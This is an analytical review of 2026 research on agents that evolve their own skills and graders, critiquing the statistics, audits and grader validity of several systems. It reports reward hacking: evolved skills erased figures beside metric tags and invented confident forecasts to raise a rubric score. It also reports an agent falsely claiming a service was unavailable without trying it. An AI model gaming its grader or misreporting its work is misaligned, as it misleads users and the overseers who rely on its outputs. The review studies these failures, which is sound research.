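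The researchers ran each configuration with three random seeds. Their reference loop also used 100 rounds to improve skills, but it trained on correct verdicts, or on the rubric for reports. They define lift as the agent's best score on the locked set in any round minus its starting score. Retention is Double Ratchet's lift divided by the reference loop's.

| Task | Training tasks | Anchor items | Locked tasks | Lift retained |
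|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 60 | 10 | 40 | 106% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 59 | 10 | 40 | 110% |
| Reports | 73 | 10 | 48 | 88% |

On MBPP+ and Spider, the confidence interval for the difference between the two loops' best scores included zero, so the figures above 100% are not evidence that an evolved grader works better than correct verdicts. For reports, the reference is only a rubric, and some skills evolved to exploit it, as the next section describes.

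### Peak scores on small sets

Retention compares each loop's best round, and the best of 100 noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Zhang and colleagues put the noise at about five percentage points per round. If that figure is the standard deviation and the rounds are independent, the best of 100 rounds would score about 12 points above the average even if the agent never improved.

An earlier control run in *Ratchet*, by Zhang and colleagues, shows the effect. *Ratchet* also used 40 held-out MBPP+ tasks, Opus 4.7 and 100 rounds. An agent that was not allowed any skills rose from 28.3% to a peak of 37.5%, while the full skill loop rose from 25.8% to a peak of 65.8%. By the measure used for Double Ratchet, the agent with no skills would have "retained" 23% of the full loop's lift.

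The improvement from skills on MBPP+ is still real. The full loop's average score rose 32.8 points from the first ten rounds to the last ten, while the control's rose 0.2. These averages are much less sensitive to one lucky round than peak scores are. Zhang and colleagues also report averages over the last ten rounds for Double Ratchet, but they calculate retention from peaks.

Luck matters more on Spider, where both loops produced their smallest gains. Two of the three Double Ratchet runs peaked between 45% and 50%, a gain of roughly 17 to 22 points over the agent's initial success rate of 28.5%, by one of the paper's figures. If chance added nine points, as it did in the MBPP+ control, it would account for about half of that gain. With a gain of this size, the difference between 100% and 110% retention is also less than one query out of 40.

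Chance adds a similar amount to both lifts, which pulls retention towards 100%. Suppose the reference loop truly gained ten points and Double Ratchet only five. If chance added nine points to each, the reported retention would be 14/19, or 74%, when the true figure is 50%. High retention on a task with a small lift is therefore weak evidence that the two loops learned equally well.

Zhang and colleagues also count tasks that the original agent never solved but that a loop solved at least once. On MBPP+ and Spider, Double Ratchet solved more of these than the reference loop. Luck can affect this measure even more. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time has a 90% chance of failing all five screening attempts. Even if it learns nothing, it then has an 87% chance of solving the task at least once in 100 rounds.

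*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found that noisy validation scores create false peaks when a system evolves agents. Averaging 16 runs at each selection step raised the average final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best version's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. Repeated runs would also make Double Ratchet's score steadier in each round, but 40 tasks would still be a small sample of the tasks that users bring.

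### The rollback uses the locked set

Zhang and colleagues state that no loop ever reads the locked set, but they also write that the skill loop's rollback stays "pinned to the locked test set". These statements are hard to reconcile.

Rollback keeps the agent's performance from declining for long. In *Ratchet*, the system flags a round if the held-out score falls more than ten points below the best so far. After five flagged rounds in a row, it restores the skills from the best round. If Double Ratchet does this with scores from the locked set, those scores help decide which skills the agent keeps. On MBPP+ and Spider, the locked-set scores come from the correct verdicts that the system is supposed to work without.

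This probably had little effect on the results, because rollbacks were rare and a version without rollback or the safeguards on grader selection scored just as well on the locked set. The reference loop handles skills in the same way, so the comparison between the two loops is still reasonably fair. But the locked set is no longer a clean test of the final skills, and a developer without correct verdicts could not copy this part of the system. A second locked set, scored once after all the choices had been made, would provide a clean test.

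### Were the evolved graders' verdicts correct?

The agent's improvement does not settle this question, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the graders' verdicts with the reference verdicts for the locked set. On MBPP+, agreement rose by 21 percentage points as the grader evolved. On both MBPP+ and Spider, the combined grader's peak agreement was higher than that of its model judge alone.

For reports, agreement reached 84% on a test that used two versions of each of the 48 locked sections, one by the original agent and one reference version. The reference versions passed by definition, and the agent's versions almost always failed. A grader that only recognised the reference versions, perhaps by their citation style, would have scored close to 100%. The 84% therefore does not show that the grader can tell the agent's good reports from its bad ones, which the skill loop requires.

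The most informative result comes from Spider, where the evolved grader's agreement with the correct verdicts fell from 85% to 50% when a fuller prompt left mostly failures in which the query ran without errors but returned wrong values. The fuller prompt listed the database's columns and their types, sample values for date columns and rules for Snowflake's version of SQL. The agent's initial success rate rose from 21.1% to 32.9%, an increase of just over half rather than the rough doubling that Zhang and colleagues report.

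Imagine a request for revenue by region and a query that adds up order values before refunds. The query has correct syntax, groups by region and returns a plausible table. One grader that evolved for Spider was

`(any missing_group_by spec_sql_mismatch)`

and its `missing_group_by` detector has nothing to object to here. Only `spec_sql_mismatch`, which compares the query with the request, could catch the error, and it would have to know that revenue should exclude refunds.

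### Does the grader only need to give direction?

Zhang and colleagues accept that the Spider grader was inaccurate but argue that this mattered little, describing its role as "directional, not absolute". In training, the grader picks out attempts from which the system can write new skills. The records of those attempts contain concrete error text, which is useful even if some of the pass and fail labels are wrong.

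The researchers point out that Double Ratchet kept the full lift on Spider despite the 50% agreement. Two of the three Spider runs settled on a weak grader with one detector, but their peak scores were no worse than those of the third run, whose grader had two. The Spider graders also passed between 41% and 83% of training attempts, which the researchers take as a sign that the graders were doing real grading.

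The pass rate is weak evidence, since a coin toss would pass about half of the attempts. The argument about error text is better, but it applies more to the first Spider prompt than to the second. Most of the remaining failures are queries that run cleanly and produce no error message, so any useful text about them would have to come from the detectors or a model's own diagnosis.

A grader gives direction only if it passes good work more often than bad work. Whether this grader did so depends on which outputs the 50% agreement refers to. If half of the test outputs were correct, it passed good and bad queries equally often and gave no direction. If only a third were correct, it could still have given some. For example, a grader that passed 90% of the good queries and 70% of the bad ones would also agree with the correct verdicts 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the balance only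 for reports, where it was half and half.

The same gap affects the comparison with a grader that fails everything. Suppose the Spider outputs were ordinary attempts by the original agent, which succeeded 28.5% to 32.9% of the time. Always failing them would then score 67% to 72%, well above the evolved grader's 50% with the second prompt. With the first prompt, the agent succeeded 21.1% of the time, so always failing its outputs would score 79%, and the evolved grader's 85% would be only a modest improvement. If instead half the outputs were correct, always failing them would score 50% with either prompt, so the evolved grader would be far better with the first prompt and no better with the second. Whatever the balance, either always passing or always failing the outputs would score at least 50%.

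Practice may be enough to explain how the agent improved so much with such a grader. The version without safeguards had a grader that passed nearly everything on the report tasks, yet its agent scored as well as Double Ratchet's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that practice alone improves skills.

The false-pass experiments in *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, by the same team, support this explanation. MBPP+ was one of the task sets on which the agent's score held up even when 70% of failures were turned into passes and the loop had almost stopped retiring skills. Because the MBPP+ score can hold up despite so many false passes, 106% retention on MBPP+ cannot show that Double Ratchet's grader was accurate.

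It is also unclear how well an agent would learn from a grader that fails every attempt. The skill writer would see only failures, and the loop would retire each skill once it had enough trials. The nearest test used a very strict model judge for report writing, which wrongly failed about 95% of good work and passed only about 1% of bad work. Compared with runs using correct verdicts, the loop retired about ten skills per run for poor performance instead of one or two, and the agent's final score was 2.4 points higher. But the loop with correct verdicts had not beaten an agent without skills on those tasks, so there was no improvement for strict grading to preserve. A run on Spider with every training attempt marked as failed, and another with random verdicts, would show how much of the agent's improvement there depends on the evolved grader.

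## What happened when evolved skills gamed the grader?

Zhang and colleagues found that some of the agent's skills raised the rubric score on report-writing tasks in the Double Ratchet experiments while making the reports worse. A separate model judge exposed the problem, but that judge also had a fault.

### Tags in place of numbers

The agent wrote each report section from evidence cards, which contain the facts and figures. It also had to tag its figures inline with the name of the metric behind them, and a later pipeline step renders these tags for the reader. The rubric covered evidence, metric tags, calibration of claims, structure and style. The criterion for metric tags was the number of tags in a section.

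If a card gives revenue growth of 12%, a correct sentence would be "Revenue grew 12% [revenue_growth]". The sentence "Revenue grew [revenue_growth]" has just as many tags but omits the figure. In the rounds with the highest rubric scores, about 30% of the tags had no value beside them. The skills also led the agent to invent confident forecasts, which satisfied the rubric's style criteria.

The rubric score rose by 0.26 from about 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaming accounts for only part of this gain. The agent's short prompt left out several of the rubric's mechanical requirements, and a single skill that spelled them out produced most of the improvement in the report runs.

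The rubric stayed the same throughout, so the skills exploited a fixed grader and not one that the loop had loosened.

### How the audit judge compared reports

Zhang and colleagues kept an audit judge, running on Claude Opus 4.8, outside both loops. For each of the 48 locked sections, they paired the agent's report from before any evolution with its report from the run's best round, and separately with its report from the last round. They did this for three seeds each of the reference loop, Double Ratchet, and Double Ratchet without its safeguards, which gave 864 pairs.

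The judge compared each pair of reports twice, with the order swapped the second time. A report won only if the judge chose it both times; otherwise the pair was a tie. A judge that always chose the report shown first would produce only ties, so this rule removes the effect of that preference. A judge that chose at random would tie on half the pairs and split the rest evenly, so a win rate of 50% means no overall preference.

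The win rate leaves out ties, so it can make the result look more decisive than it was across all comparisons. If 30% of pairs were ties, a 77% win rate would mean the new report won 54% of all pairs.

In this first audit, the judge preferred the original reports in 88% of decided pairs. Its written reasons included unrendered placeholders and fabricated conviction, consistent with the missing numbers and invented forecasts.

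### The repair

The researchers added a detector for erased values. It looks up the metric that each tag names and reports a defect if the metric has a numeric value but no numeral appears near the tag. They put the detector where the skill loop decides which attempts to record as failures, so that missing numbers would lead to new skills. They also rewrote the hints that accompany recorded failures to teach the agent to write the value as well as the tag.

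When the researchers ran the loops again, the share of erased tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose to 0.850. The agent could therefore score at least as well without dropping the numbers. The paper's abstract attributes the repair to one detector, but the researchers also changed the hints, so the rerun cannot show whether the detector alone would have been enough.

The detector also accepts a number next to a tag whether the number is right or wrong, and it does not catch invented forecasts.

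### The audit judge rejected the repaired reports too

The repair hardly changed the audit judge's verdict. The evolved reports won 12.2% of decided pairs before the repair and 12.6% after it. Zhang and colleagues read the judge's reasons for the remaining losses and found objections to the raw tag syntax, which the pipeline requires.

The judge's generic instructions were to assess a report's overall value to the reader as a senior editor would, without covering the pipeline's conventions. The researchers therefore wrote "task-aware" instructions explaining that citations and metric tags are required and that a later step renders them. Under these instructions, a tag without a nearby value still counted as a defect, and fabricated figures were disqualifying. The same judge then compared the same stored pairs again, both those from before the repair and those from after it.

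| Win rate of evolved reports | Generic instructions | Task-aware instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.122 | 0.515 |
| After the repair | 0.126 | 0.770 |

In each row, the reports are identical and only the instructions differ. Explaining the format raised the win rate by 39 points before the repair and by 64 points after it. In each column, the instructions are the same and the reports come from different runs. Under the task-aware instructions, the repair raised the win rate by about 25 points, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that it improved the content. (The second set of runs also had a fourth seed for both versions of Double Ratchet, bringing it to 1,056 pairs, so the rows differ in slightly more than the repair.)

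Under the generic instructions, reports with 30% of their values erased did almost exactly as badly as reports with 1% erased. The win rate in the first audit therefore could not have revealed the gaming, because the judge would have rejected the evolved reports anyway for containing tags. The useful evidence in that audit was the judge's written reasons and the count of erased values.

Under the task-aware instructions, the reports from before the repair won about half of the decided pairs. If those instructions are better, the gamed reports were about as good as the originals overall, and the 88% figure greatly overstated the damage.

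### What the 77% measures

The final figure of 77% is good evidence that the repair helped, but weaker evidence that the evolved reports had better content than the originals. The original agent's prompt did not mention some of the rubric's mechanical requirements. If its reports lacked required tags, a judge given that requirement could mark them down for that alone. Part of the 77% may therefore come from following the format, which a developer could have achieved by adding a few lines to the prompt.

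The win rates also combine all three kinds of loop, including the reference loop trained on the rubric and the version of Double Ratchet without safeguards. The 77% therefore applies to evolved skills in general and cannot show that Double Ratchet's own grader was good.

The 1,056 pairs cover only 48 sections, so there is less data than the number of pairs suggests. The margin of error on the 77% would be about 2.5 points if all the pairs were unrelated, but it is about 12 points if each section counts only once, even assuming no ties. By the same cautious count, the 25-point effect of the repair has a margin of roughly 18 points. The effect is probably real, but this calculation ignores differences between runs, and there were only three or four runs of each kind.

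### What happened without the safeguards

Zhang and colleagues ran two more versions of Double Ratchet to find out which parts of the design keep its grader valid. In one, they removed the rollback of skills and the anchor guards, which are rules that exclude any grader that gives no usable verdict on the anchor or the same verdict on everything.

On the report tasks, the search settled on a grader that almost never reported a defect in all three runs. Without the guards, the selection score did not penalise a grader for giving no usable judgement on the anchor, so this grader received a perfect score. It passed 94% to 100% of the training work, compared with 75% to 83% for the graders selected with the guards in place.

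The other version kept the guards but removed the detector lifecycle (the birth gate, the shadow stage and retirement), so every detector the system proposed became available immediately and stayed available. Selection scores and agreement with held-out labels remained in the normal range.

The researchers attribute the difference to the effect of a bad component. A useless detector has no effect unless the search selects it, which the anchor makes unlikely, but a bad skill goes straight into the agent's prompt and can make its work worse. Results also depend on how skills are managed. In *Ratchet*, Zhang and colleagues retired skills after only 20 trials, with a stricter threshold, and the agent's average score fell by 1.9 points instead of rising.

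The evidence that anchor guards matter is fairly strong, but report writing had little need for the detector lifecycle. The hand-written starting checks already contained a nearly optimal combination for this task, so the search hardly needed new detectors. The lifecycle might matter more for programming, where the grader improved considerably as it evolved. The held-out labels for reports were also undemanding, as described earlier.

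### Why a better agent does not prove that the grader is valid

The agent scored as well with the collapsed grader as with a properly selected one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to practice.

A few recorded failures may be enough for this. With 73 training tasks in each round, a grader that passes 97% of attempts records about two failures per round. The skill writer looks back over six rounds by default, so it may find the three similar failures it needs. On the report tasks, one skill could produce most of the gain.

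If the agent improves about equally under a valid grader and an empty one, its improvement is no evidence that the grader is valid. Whether the grader is valid becomes important once someone uses it for another purpose. For example, a company that used the collapsed grader to decide which reports need a human check would send almost all of them out unchecked.

The result is weaker on the report tasks, because the agent's score there comes from the rubric that skills had already exploited. The programming and database scores don't have this problem. But Zhang and colleagues found the 94% to 100% pass rate on the report tasks, so the clearest example of an empty grader comes from the task where the agent's score is least reliable.

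*SkillCoach* (2026), a system that evolves rubrics for how agents use their skills, avoids this problem by checking the rubrics directly. Human annotators wrote references listing the right skills for a task, the key steps and their order. A model that had not generated the rubrics then compared the rubrics with these references. The researchers deliberately left out whether agents completed their tasks. Coverage of the annotators' key points rose from 71.6% to 83.7% as the rubrics evolved, so the rubrics became more complete, but a judge could still apply a complete rubric incorrectly.

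### How independent was the audit?

The automated loops did not use the audit judge's verdicts, so the skills could not adapt to them during a run. But the researchers designed the repair in response to the judge's objections and tested it on the same 48 sections. When the result was still poor, they revised the judge's instructions and applied the revised judge to the same pairs. By then, the sections were no longer fresh test data for either the repair or the new instructions.

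Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to change the instructions. An editor who does not know that tags will be rendered later cannot fairly assess a draft that contains them, and the judge's explanations showed that this was the problem. The researchers also applied the new instructions to the older, gamed reports and published all four win rates, so readers can see how much the result depends on the wording of the instructions.

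Still, they looked for a fault in the judge only after it had rejected their repaired reports. Before the repair, they had taken almost the same win rate as evidence of gaming. If the first result after the repair had been favourable, they would have had less reason to examine the instructions. The new instructions also name the defect that the repair removes, so some increase in the win rate was likely.

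Opus 4.8 is only partly independent of the agent, because it is a newer model from the same family. A general preference for Claude's style would not favour either side, since Opus 4.7 wrote both reports in each pair. Shared blind spots are a greater concern, because if neither model detects a certain kind of unsupported claim, evolved reports could contain more such claims and still win. Another paper by the same team, *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, did use a judge from a different model family, which was not told which reports contained planted defects.

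*SiriusDeliver* (2026), which describes a system for building data warehouses at Tencent, uses a broader panel to compare work produced with original and evolved skills. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each judge every pair in both orders, and a version wins only if at least two of them choose it consistently. This protects against the peculiarities of one model family. It might not have prevented the error in the Double Ratchet audit, because three judges with the same generic instructions might all have penalized the tags.

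Zhang and colleagues describe the audit judge as a stand-in for the human approval that a real deployment would keep. They report no panel of human readers, so nobody has checked whether people would agree with either version of the judge.

### What a fresh test would need

A new test would use different sections, preferably from reports that supplied none of the earlier sections, and the researchers would finalize the judge's instructions before seeing any results. They could also render the tags before judging, so that the judge gets the same text as a reader and needs no explanation of the format. The original agent's prompt should include the format requirements, so that the evolved reports don't win merely by following rules the original agent was not given.

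The judge itself needs a test on cases with known answers. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) provides a useful example. It uses a model judge to label which items of a skill survive when a model rewrites the skill. The researchers repeated the labelling on 1,800 items with the same judge, a second judge and a third from another model family. The second judge matched the main one on 87.2% of the labels for rewritten skills, with a kappa of 0.74. The researchers also replaced the rewritten skill with one for an unrelated task, so every item should count as lost. Two judges marked only 1.3% and 1.5% of the items as kept.

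The report audit could use similar controls. In one, the judge would compare a sound report with a copy whose numbers had been deleted, and should prefer the sound one. In another, it would compare two copies of a report that differ only in whether the tags have been rendered. If format is not supposed to count, it should show no preference. The second control would probably have exposed the problem with the generic instructions before anyone relied on them.

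Judges from several model families and human readers who do not know which system wrote which report could then compare the new reports. The results should include the number of ties and a separate win rate for each kind of loop. To test whether a valid grader leads to better reports, the judges would also need to compare Double Ratchet's reports directly with those from the version whose grader passed nearly everything.

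## What can check a changing grader when no labelled answers exist?

Double Ratchet uses ten labelled examples to choose between graders, but a developer may not have even those. Without labels, nobody can measure how often a new grader is right, so the system needs another way to choose between the old and new versions. Some systems from 2026 compare the evidence behind each grader's verdicts, or test whether a rubric can tell similar answers apart. Others also restrict how a grader may change, but still consult correct answers at one point in the loop.

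### Comparing graders by their evidence

Lin and colleagues designed Verify by Doing for an agent that gets no feedback on its task. The system edits the written instructions, skills and checks of both the agent and the grader, without retraining the model behind them. Nothing it learns on one task carries over to the next.

The grader can open files and query the application the agent worked in, so it does not have to rely on the agent's account. In one task, the agent had to send a press release to contacts listed in a spreadsheet. Both initial attempts got a "not found" error and sent nothing. The grader read the contacts using a different operation. The system added that operation to the agent's instructions and told the grader to test any later claim that a file was unavailable. The revised agent then sent the release to three eligible outlets.

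A run has three rounds with two attempts in each. In the first round, the original agent makes both attempts, the grader inspects them, and the system keeps the better one. An editor model then proposes changes to the agent, the grader or both. Each later round tests the proposals in five steps:

1. The current agent and the proposed agent each make a fresh attempt.
2. The current grader and the proposed grader inspect the same attempts, and each writes a report.
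3. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the two reports twice, in opposite orders. The new grader replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its report both times.
4. The system uses the findings of whichever grader it kept to select the best attempt so far, which may come from an earlier round.
5. The new agent replaces the old one only if the system selects its own fresh attempt, and only if that attempt clearly beats its rivals in both orders.

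The last two steps are separate because a better grader may show that an old attempt was the best one. That is a reason to submit the old attempt, but not evidence that the new agent is any good. The reviewer can also answer "undecided", which keeps the old grader in place. The reviewer's instructions include a warning that more queries or more confident writing do not make a report better.

### The budget workbook

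In the budget task from the first section, the agent had to divide a tour's costs and income between a tour manager and a production company. The reviewer compared the original grader, which checked only labels and headers, with a proposed one that used four lookups to read the expense and revenue cells. The reviewer preferred the proposed grader's report whichever report came first, so the system adopted that grader, but the selected workbook did not change.

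The new grader was better, but it had not verified the whole budget. The researchers later recomputed nine sums and seven net figures from the cells it had retrieved. Those calculations confirm the arithmetic but not who paid for what. If the agent had listed a $400 hotel bill under the tour manager when the production company had paid it, the combined total would still be correct. Catching that mistake requires comparing the workbook with the source records. The reviewer's preference means only that one report had better evidence than the other, and a grader with better evidence can still reach the wrong verdict.

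### Did the agent improve?

Lin and colleagues tested the system on three sets of tasks. AutomationBench has 600 office workflows and checks the saved state of the applications. The Banking set has 97 customer conversations and checks both the database and the agent's messages. The third set has 133 professional documents from GDPval, and a separate model scored them with official rubrics. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, filled every role in the loop. The first two columns show pass rates and the third shows average rubric scores, all in per cent.

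| | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six, chosen by the original grader | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| Best rival without outside feedback | 33.7 | 45.4 | 80.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| The same, without new inspections | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| The same, with the grader frozen | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| Reference that uses benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

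Verify by Doing led the best rival by 3.3 points on AutomationBench. That lead is not conclusive on its own, because results varied by about two points between runs and each method had only three runs. But Verify by Doing also led on the other two sets, and on all three with a second model, so the improvement is probably real.

The best competing method on AutomationBench was a modified version of Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine, which normally uses labelled examples to decide when to replace its grader. Lin and colleagues removed the labels because the comparison allowed none, and had a model assess the graders' reports instead. They also acknowledge that a limit of six attempts may reduce the system's branching search to a single sequence of updates. The result therefore does not show that Verify by Doing would beat the original system with its labels.

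The reference in the last row shows how much correct scores help. It uses a search method that Lin and colleagues also ran without benchmark scores, and adding the scores raised its result on AutomationBench from 31.8% to 42.6%. Verify by Doing achieved about half of that gain without benchmark scores. Part of the reference's advantage comes from using the scores to choose its final output, which a developer without labels could not do.

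Revising the grader contributed less than inspecting the work. On AutomationBench, freezing the grader lowered the score by 1.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs, while removing new inspections lowered it by 2.7. Both changes lowered the average on all three sets. With a frozen grader, the system still beat its best rival on every set, keeping about half of its lead on AutomationBench and a little over 40% on the other two.

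### Did the grader improve?

A higher pass rate could come from better attempts, so Lin and colleagues also tested the graders on a fixed set of attempts. For each AutomationBench task, a grader had to choose one of six stored attempts. The original grader's choices passed 31.2% of the time, and the revised grader's passed 35.8%. The modified Red Queen's grader reached 33.4%. Choosing at random would score about 22%, the pass rate of a single attempt.

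The paper's best evidence that the revised graders were more accurate comes from one task. In two of the stored outputs, the agent had sent the same three invoices, totaling $7,200. One output also listed five sponsors the agent had skipped, although the instructions said to report only completed actions. The original grader's choice depended on which output it read first. The revised grader checked the final message against the instructions and chose the correct output in both orders.

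Three of the cases Lin and colleagues describe depend on this same instruction about what to leave out of the final message. A developer who noticed this could add one line to the original grader and might get some of the same benefit without any evolution.

The test also measures only how well a grader chooses between outputs. The grader must pick one even if all six fail, so the results give no false-pass rate. In the main experiment, 63% of Verify by Doing's final selections failed the benchmark's checks, so selection does not show that an output succeeded.

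### What the 89.3% rejection rate means

Lin and colleagues also tested the rule for keeping changes to the agent. They counted a change as a regression if the new agent's attempt satisfied fewer of the benchmark's checks than the competing attempt. Verify by Doing rejected 89.3% of regressions, while the modified Red Queen rejected 71.2%. Their precision, the share of accepted changes that were improvements, was almost the same, at 77.6% and 77.0% respectively. These percentages exclude ties and invalid comparisons.

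| | Verify by Doing | Modified Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions rejected | 374 | 121 |
| Regressions accepted | 45 | 49 |
| Improvements accepted | 156 | 164 |

Both systems accepted nearly the same number of regressions. Verify by Doing has the higher rejection rate because it tried many more changes that made the work worse and rejected most of them. Those rejections are useful, but the higher rate does not mean that its agents ended up with far fewer bad changes.

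A rule that rejected almost everything would also reject most regressions. The table does not include rejected improvements, but the paper's totals limit how many there could have been. Verify by Doing rejected 897 changes, of which 374 were regressions, so at most 523 were improvements. It therefore accepted at least 23% of improvements (156 of 679) but only 11% of regressions, which shows that it could tell them apart to some extent. By the same calculation, the modified Red Queen accepted at least 16% of improvements and 29% of regressions, which does not show whether it could tell them apart.

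In a task about scoring customer accounts, the strict rule rejected a proposed agent that had produced the only correct output of the three compared. The system selected that output but discarded the new agent because the final comparison treated a customer score of 50 instead of 35 as unimportant. Both scores fell in the same category, but the benchmark counted the difference.

### Evidence can be accurate and still mislead

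In one finance task, the agent had to group unpaid invoices by how long they were overdue. The report selected after two rounds was correct. In the third round, the grader mistook the time the file was saved for the date of the report. This put all six invoices in the oldest category, and the system replaced the correct report with a wrong one. Checking the file again would not have revealed the mistake, because the timestamp was accurate.

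The system adopted no new instructions in that round, so the error did not come from a bad revision. But a reviewer that made the same assumption about dates would also have approved a new grader that relied on the timestamp. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent, the grader and the reviewer may misinterpret evidence in the same way, and that their checks cannot rule out the wrong choices this would cause. Reversing the order of two reports shows whether the model prefers whichever comes first, but does not expose a mistake it makes in both orders.

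### Testing what a rubric misses

Written answers often leave no database or spreadsheet to inspect, so Chen and colleagues check whether new rubrics cover more of the task and separate answers that the old ones could not. The main version of their system, DecoEvo, uses these two checks instead of the agent's score. Rubrics became worse when the system accepted changes that raised that score.

To check coverage, an auditor model reads a question and its rubric without seeing any answers. It also has a fixed description of what such tasks require, which the researchers prepared from public instructions. It rates the rubric from 0 to 1 and must cite specific text when it claims something is missing.

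To check discrimination, the system has the agent answer the same question several times and looks for pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. The auditor compares the two answers before it sees the rubric. If it prefers one, it reads the rubric and explains what the rubric missed. For example, two answers might score 0.90 and 0.89 on a medical rubric, although only one warns about a dangerous drug interaction. If revised instructions produce a rubric that scores them 0.92 and 0.70, the new rubric distinguishes between them.

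The system tests new rubric instructions on questions that the model proposing them has not seen. It accepts them if at least one of the two measures clearly improves and neither falls by more than a small tolerance.

On HealthBench, the method needed this test to improve much on an unchanged rubric. Accepting every proposed change lowered the agent's final score by 2.4 to 2.9 points, more than removing any other part of the system did. The agent then scored only 0.7 points above a version whose rubric instructions never changed when using GPT-4o, and 0.5 to 0.8 points below it when using the two smaller Qwen models.

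The discrimination check uses pairs of answers that the current rubric scores almost equally, so the current rubric is bound to do badly on it. A new rubric that shifted scores at random would separate some of these pairs in the right direction and could appear to be an improvement. The check also leaves out pairs that the current rubric separates well, so it would not show if the new rubric ranked those wrongly. The coverage check gives some protection against both problems.

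Both checks also depend on the auditor's judgement, and the auditor runs on the same model as the agent. If that model is biased towards longer answers, a rubric that rewards length will resolve more pairs.

Chen and colleagues tested the finished rubrics against HealthBench's official criteria, which were outside the loop. With GPT-4o, the rubrics covered 51.4% of the official criteria, up from 37.8% with fixed instructions. The share of the rubrics' own criteria that matched an official one rose from 54.2% to 63.7%. Adding more criteria would tend to raise the first figure and lower the second, so the rubrics seem to have improved. A separate model did the matching, and it agreed well with human labels on 150 pairs of criteria (a kappa of 0.83). The finished rubrics still missed nearly half of the official criteria.

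Much of the agent's improvement came from an extra round of criticism rather than from better rubrics. When the researchers sent the auditor's comments straight to the model that rewrites the agent's skill and left the rubric instructions unchanged, the agent still improved about half as much.

*SkillCoach*, described earlier, does a similar check by comparing rubrics for an agent's working process with human-written references. Such rubrics matter because an agent can pass a task by trial and error without using its skills properly. Even if the references come too late to guide the loop, the comparison shows whether an internal rule made the rubrics more complete.

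### Two systems that still use correct answers

In *SkillRubric*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to answer questions about images using search and image tools. Each skill combines guidance for the agent with a rubric that rewards useful steps during training. A separate, fixed grader compares each final answer with a reference. The rubric may be too lenient if it passes an attempt with a wrong final answer, or too strict if it fails an attempt with a correct one.

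A model can propose a change to the rubric only after diagnosing a specific fault, such as unclear wording, a missing criterion or unstable judgements. Its instructions forbid changes that merely make the rubric easier to pass. The system then applies the old and new rubrics to the same 128 stored attempts. The new rubric must agree more closely with the final-answer grader than the old one does, and its pass rate can be at most ten percentage points higher.

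The limit on the pass rate directly guards against the loosening described earlier, and a developer could use it without any labels. But it applies to each revision separately, so several revisions could together raise the pass rate by far more than ten points. The rubric stays accurate over time because of the comparison with final answers, which requires a reference answer for every training task.

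Revising only the rubrics raised the average success rate on eight benchmarks from 13.6% to 16.3% with the smaller of two models, and from 25.5% to 26.3% with the larger. The larger model did not benefit on new tasks from the four benchmarks used in training. A different model graded these final results against reference answers, so a lenient rubric could not have inflated them directly.

*CoEvoSkills*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Double Ratchet), runs the grader in a separate session from the agent. The grader receives the task, the input files, the output and its own earlier tests, but not the skill or the agent's reasoning. It uses these to write executable tests. The separation prevents the agent's explanation from influencing the grader, but a similar model in a second session can still misinterpret the task in the same way.

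When the output passes all of the grader's tests, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies a hidden set of correct tests. The agent receives only a pass or fail result. A failure means the grader's tests were too weak, so the system has the grader write stronger ones. This can happen up to five times per task.

The hidden tests therefore reveal the grader's false passes. Without them, nothing would prompt the loop to continue after an output passed the grader's own tests. The hidden tests also do more than pass or fail each output, because the system keeps the skill that scored highest on them.

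Tests that are too strict are harder for this system to correct. When an output fails one of the grader's tests, the system rewrites the skill, not the tests. If a mistaken test rejects every correct output, the system can use up its limit of 15 repairs without consulting the hidden tests.

### Does every fixed grader eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, makes the strongest case for revising graders. The team argues that coding agents can now easily produce complex solutions, and that checking those solutions reliably has become the harder problem. It considers it difficult to design a training signal that works on many tasks, measures what people want and remains reliable under optimisation. It concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, so the grader has to evolve too.

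The claim is plausible for training but too broad for grading. Suppose an agent becomes so good that every program it writes passes a complete and correct set of tests. The tests no longer help to train it, because every attempt gets the same reward, but they still grade its programs correctly. A fixed grader becomes invalid only if the agent produces work that the grader misjudges. This risk is serious with a rubric or a partial test suite, but much smaller when the rules are complete and code can check them.

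Even if a fixed grader fails, a revised one may not be correct. The Qwen Team's experiments cover test suites, rubrics, automated agents and user feedback. Unlike a loop that revises itself from its own verdicts, user feedback can add information that the agent and its grader lack.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) takes the idea of a changing grader furthest by training a model that writes answers and a model that writes rubrics against each other, updating both in every training step. As the answers improve, the rubric writer has to produce finer criteria to expose the remaining faults. The researchers report better results than with fixed rubrics or other changing rubrics, and argue that competition between the models can provide a useful training signal without outside supervision.

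This arrangement encourages the rubric writer to look for faults that the answer writer has not yet fixed. But a criterion can separate two answers without being important. Penalising a medical answer for omitting a rare side effect may be useful, while penalising it for using short paragraphs probably is not. The two models also share a base model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so they are likely to have many of the same gaps in knowledge. Better benchmark results show that the answers improved, but showing that the criteria were right would require comparing the rubrics directly with human judgements.

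### Errors that internal checks can and cannot find

Internal checks work best when the model can access the evidence and interpret it correctly. In a webinar follow-up task, the agent said that the customer-record service was unavailable, although it had never tried to use it, and the original grader accepted the claim. A later check of the saved records found that the updates were missing from that attempt but present in a newer one. Similar checks can find a verdict that changes with the order of the reports, a criterion missing from a rubric, or a new rubric that passes much more of the same work.

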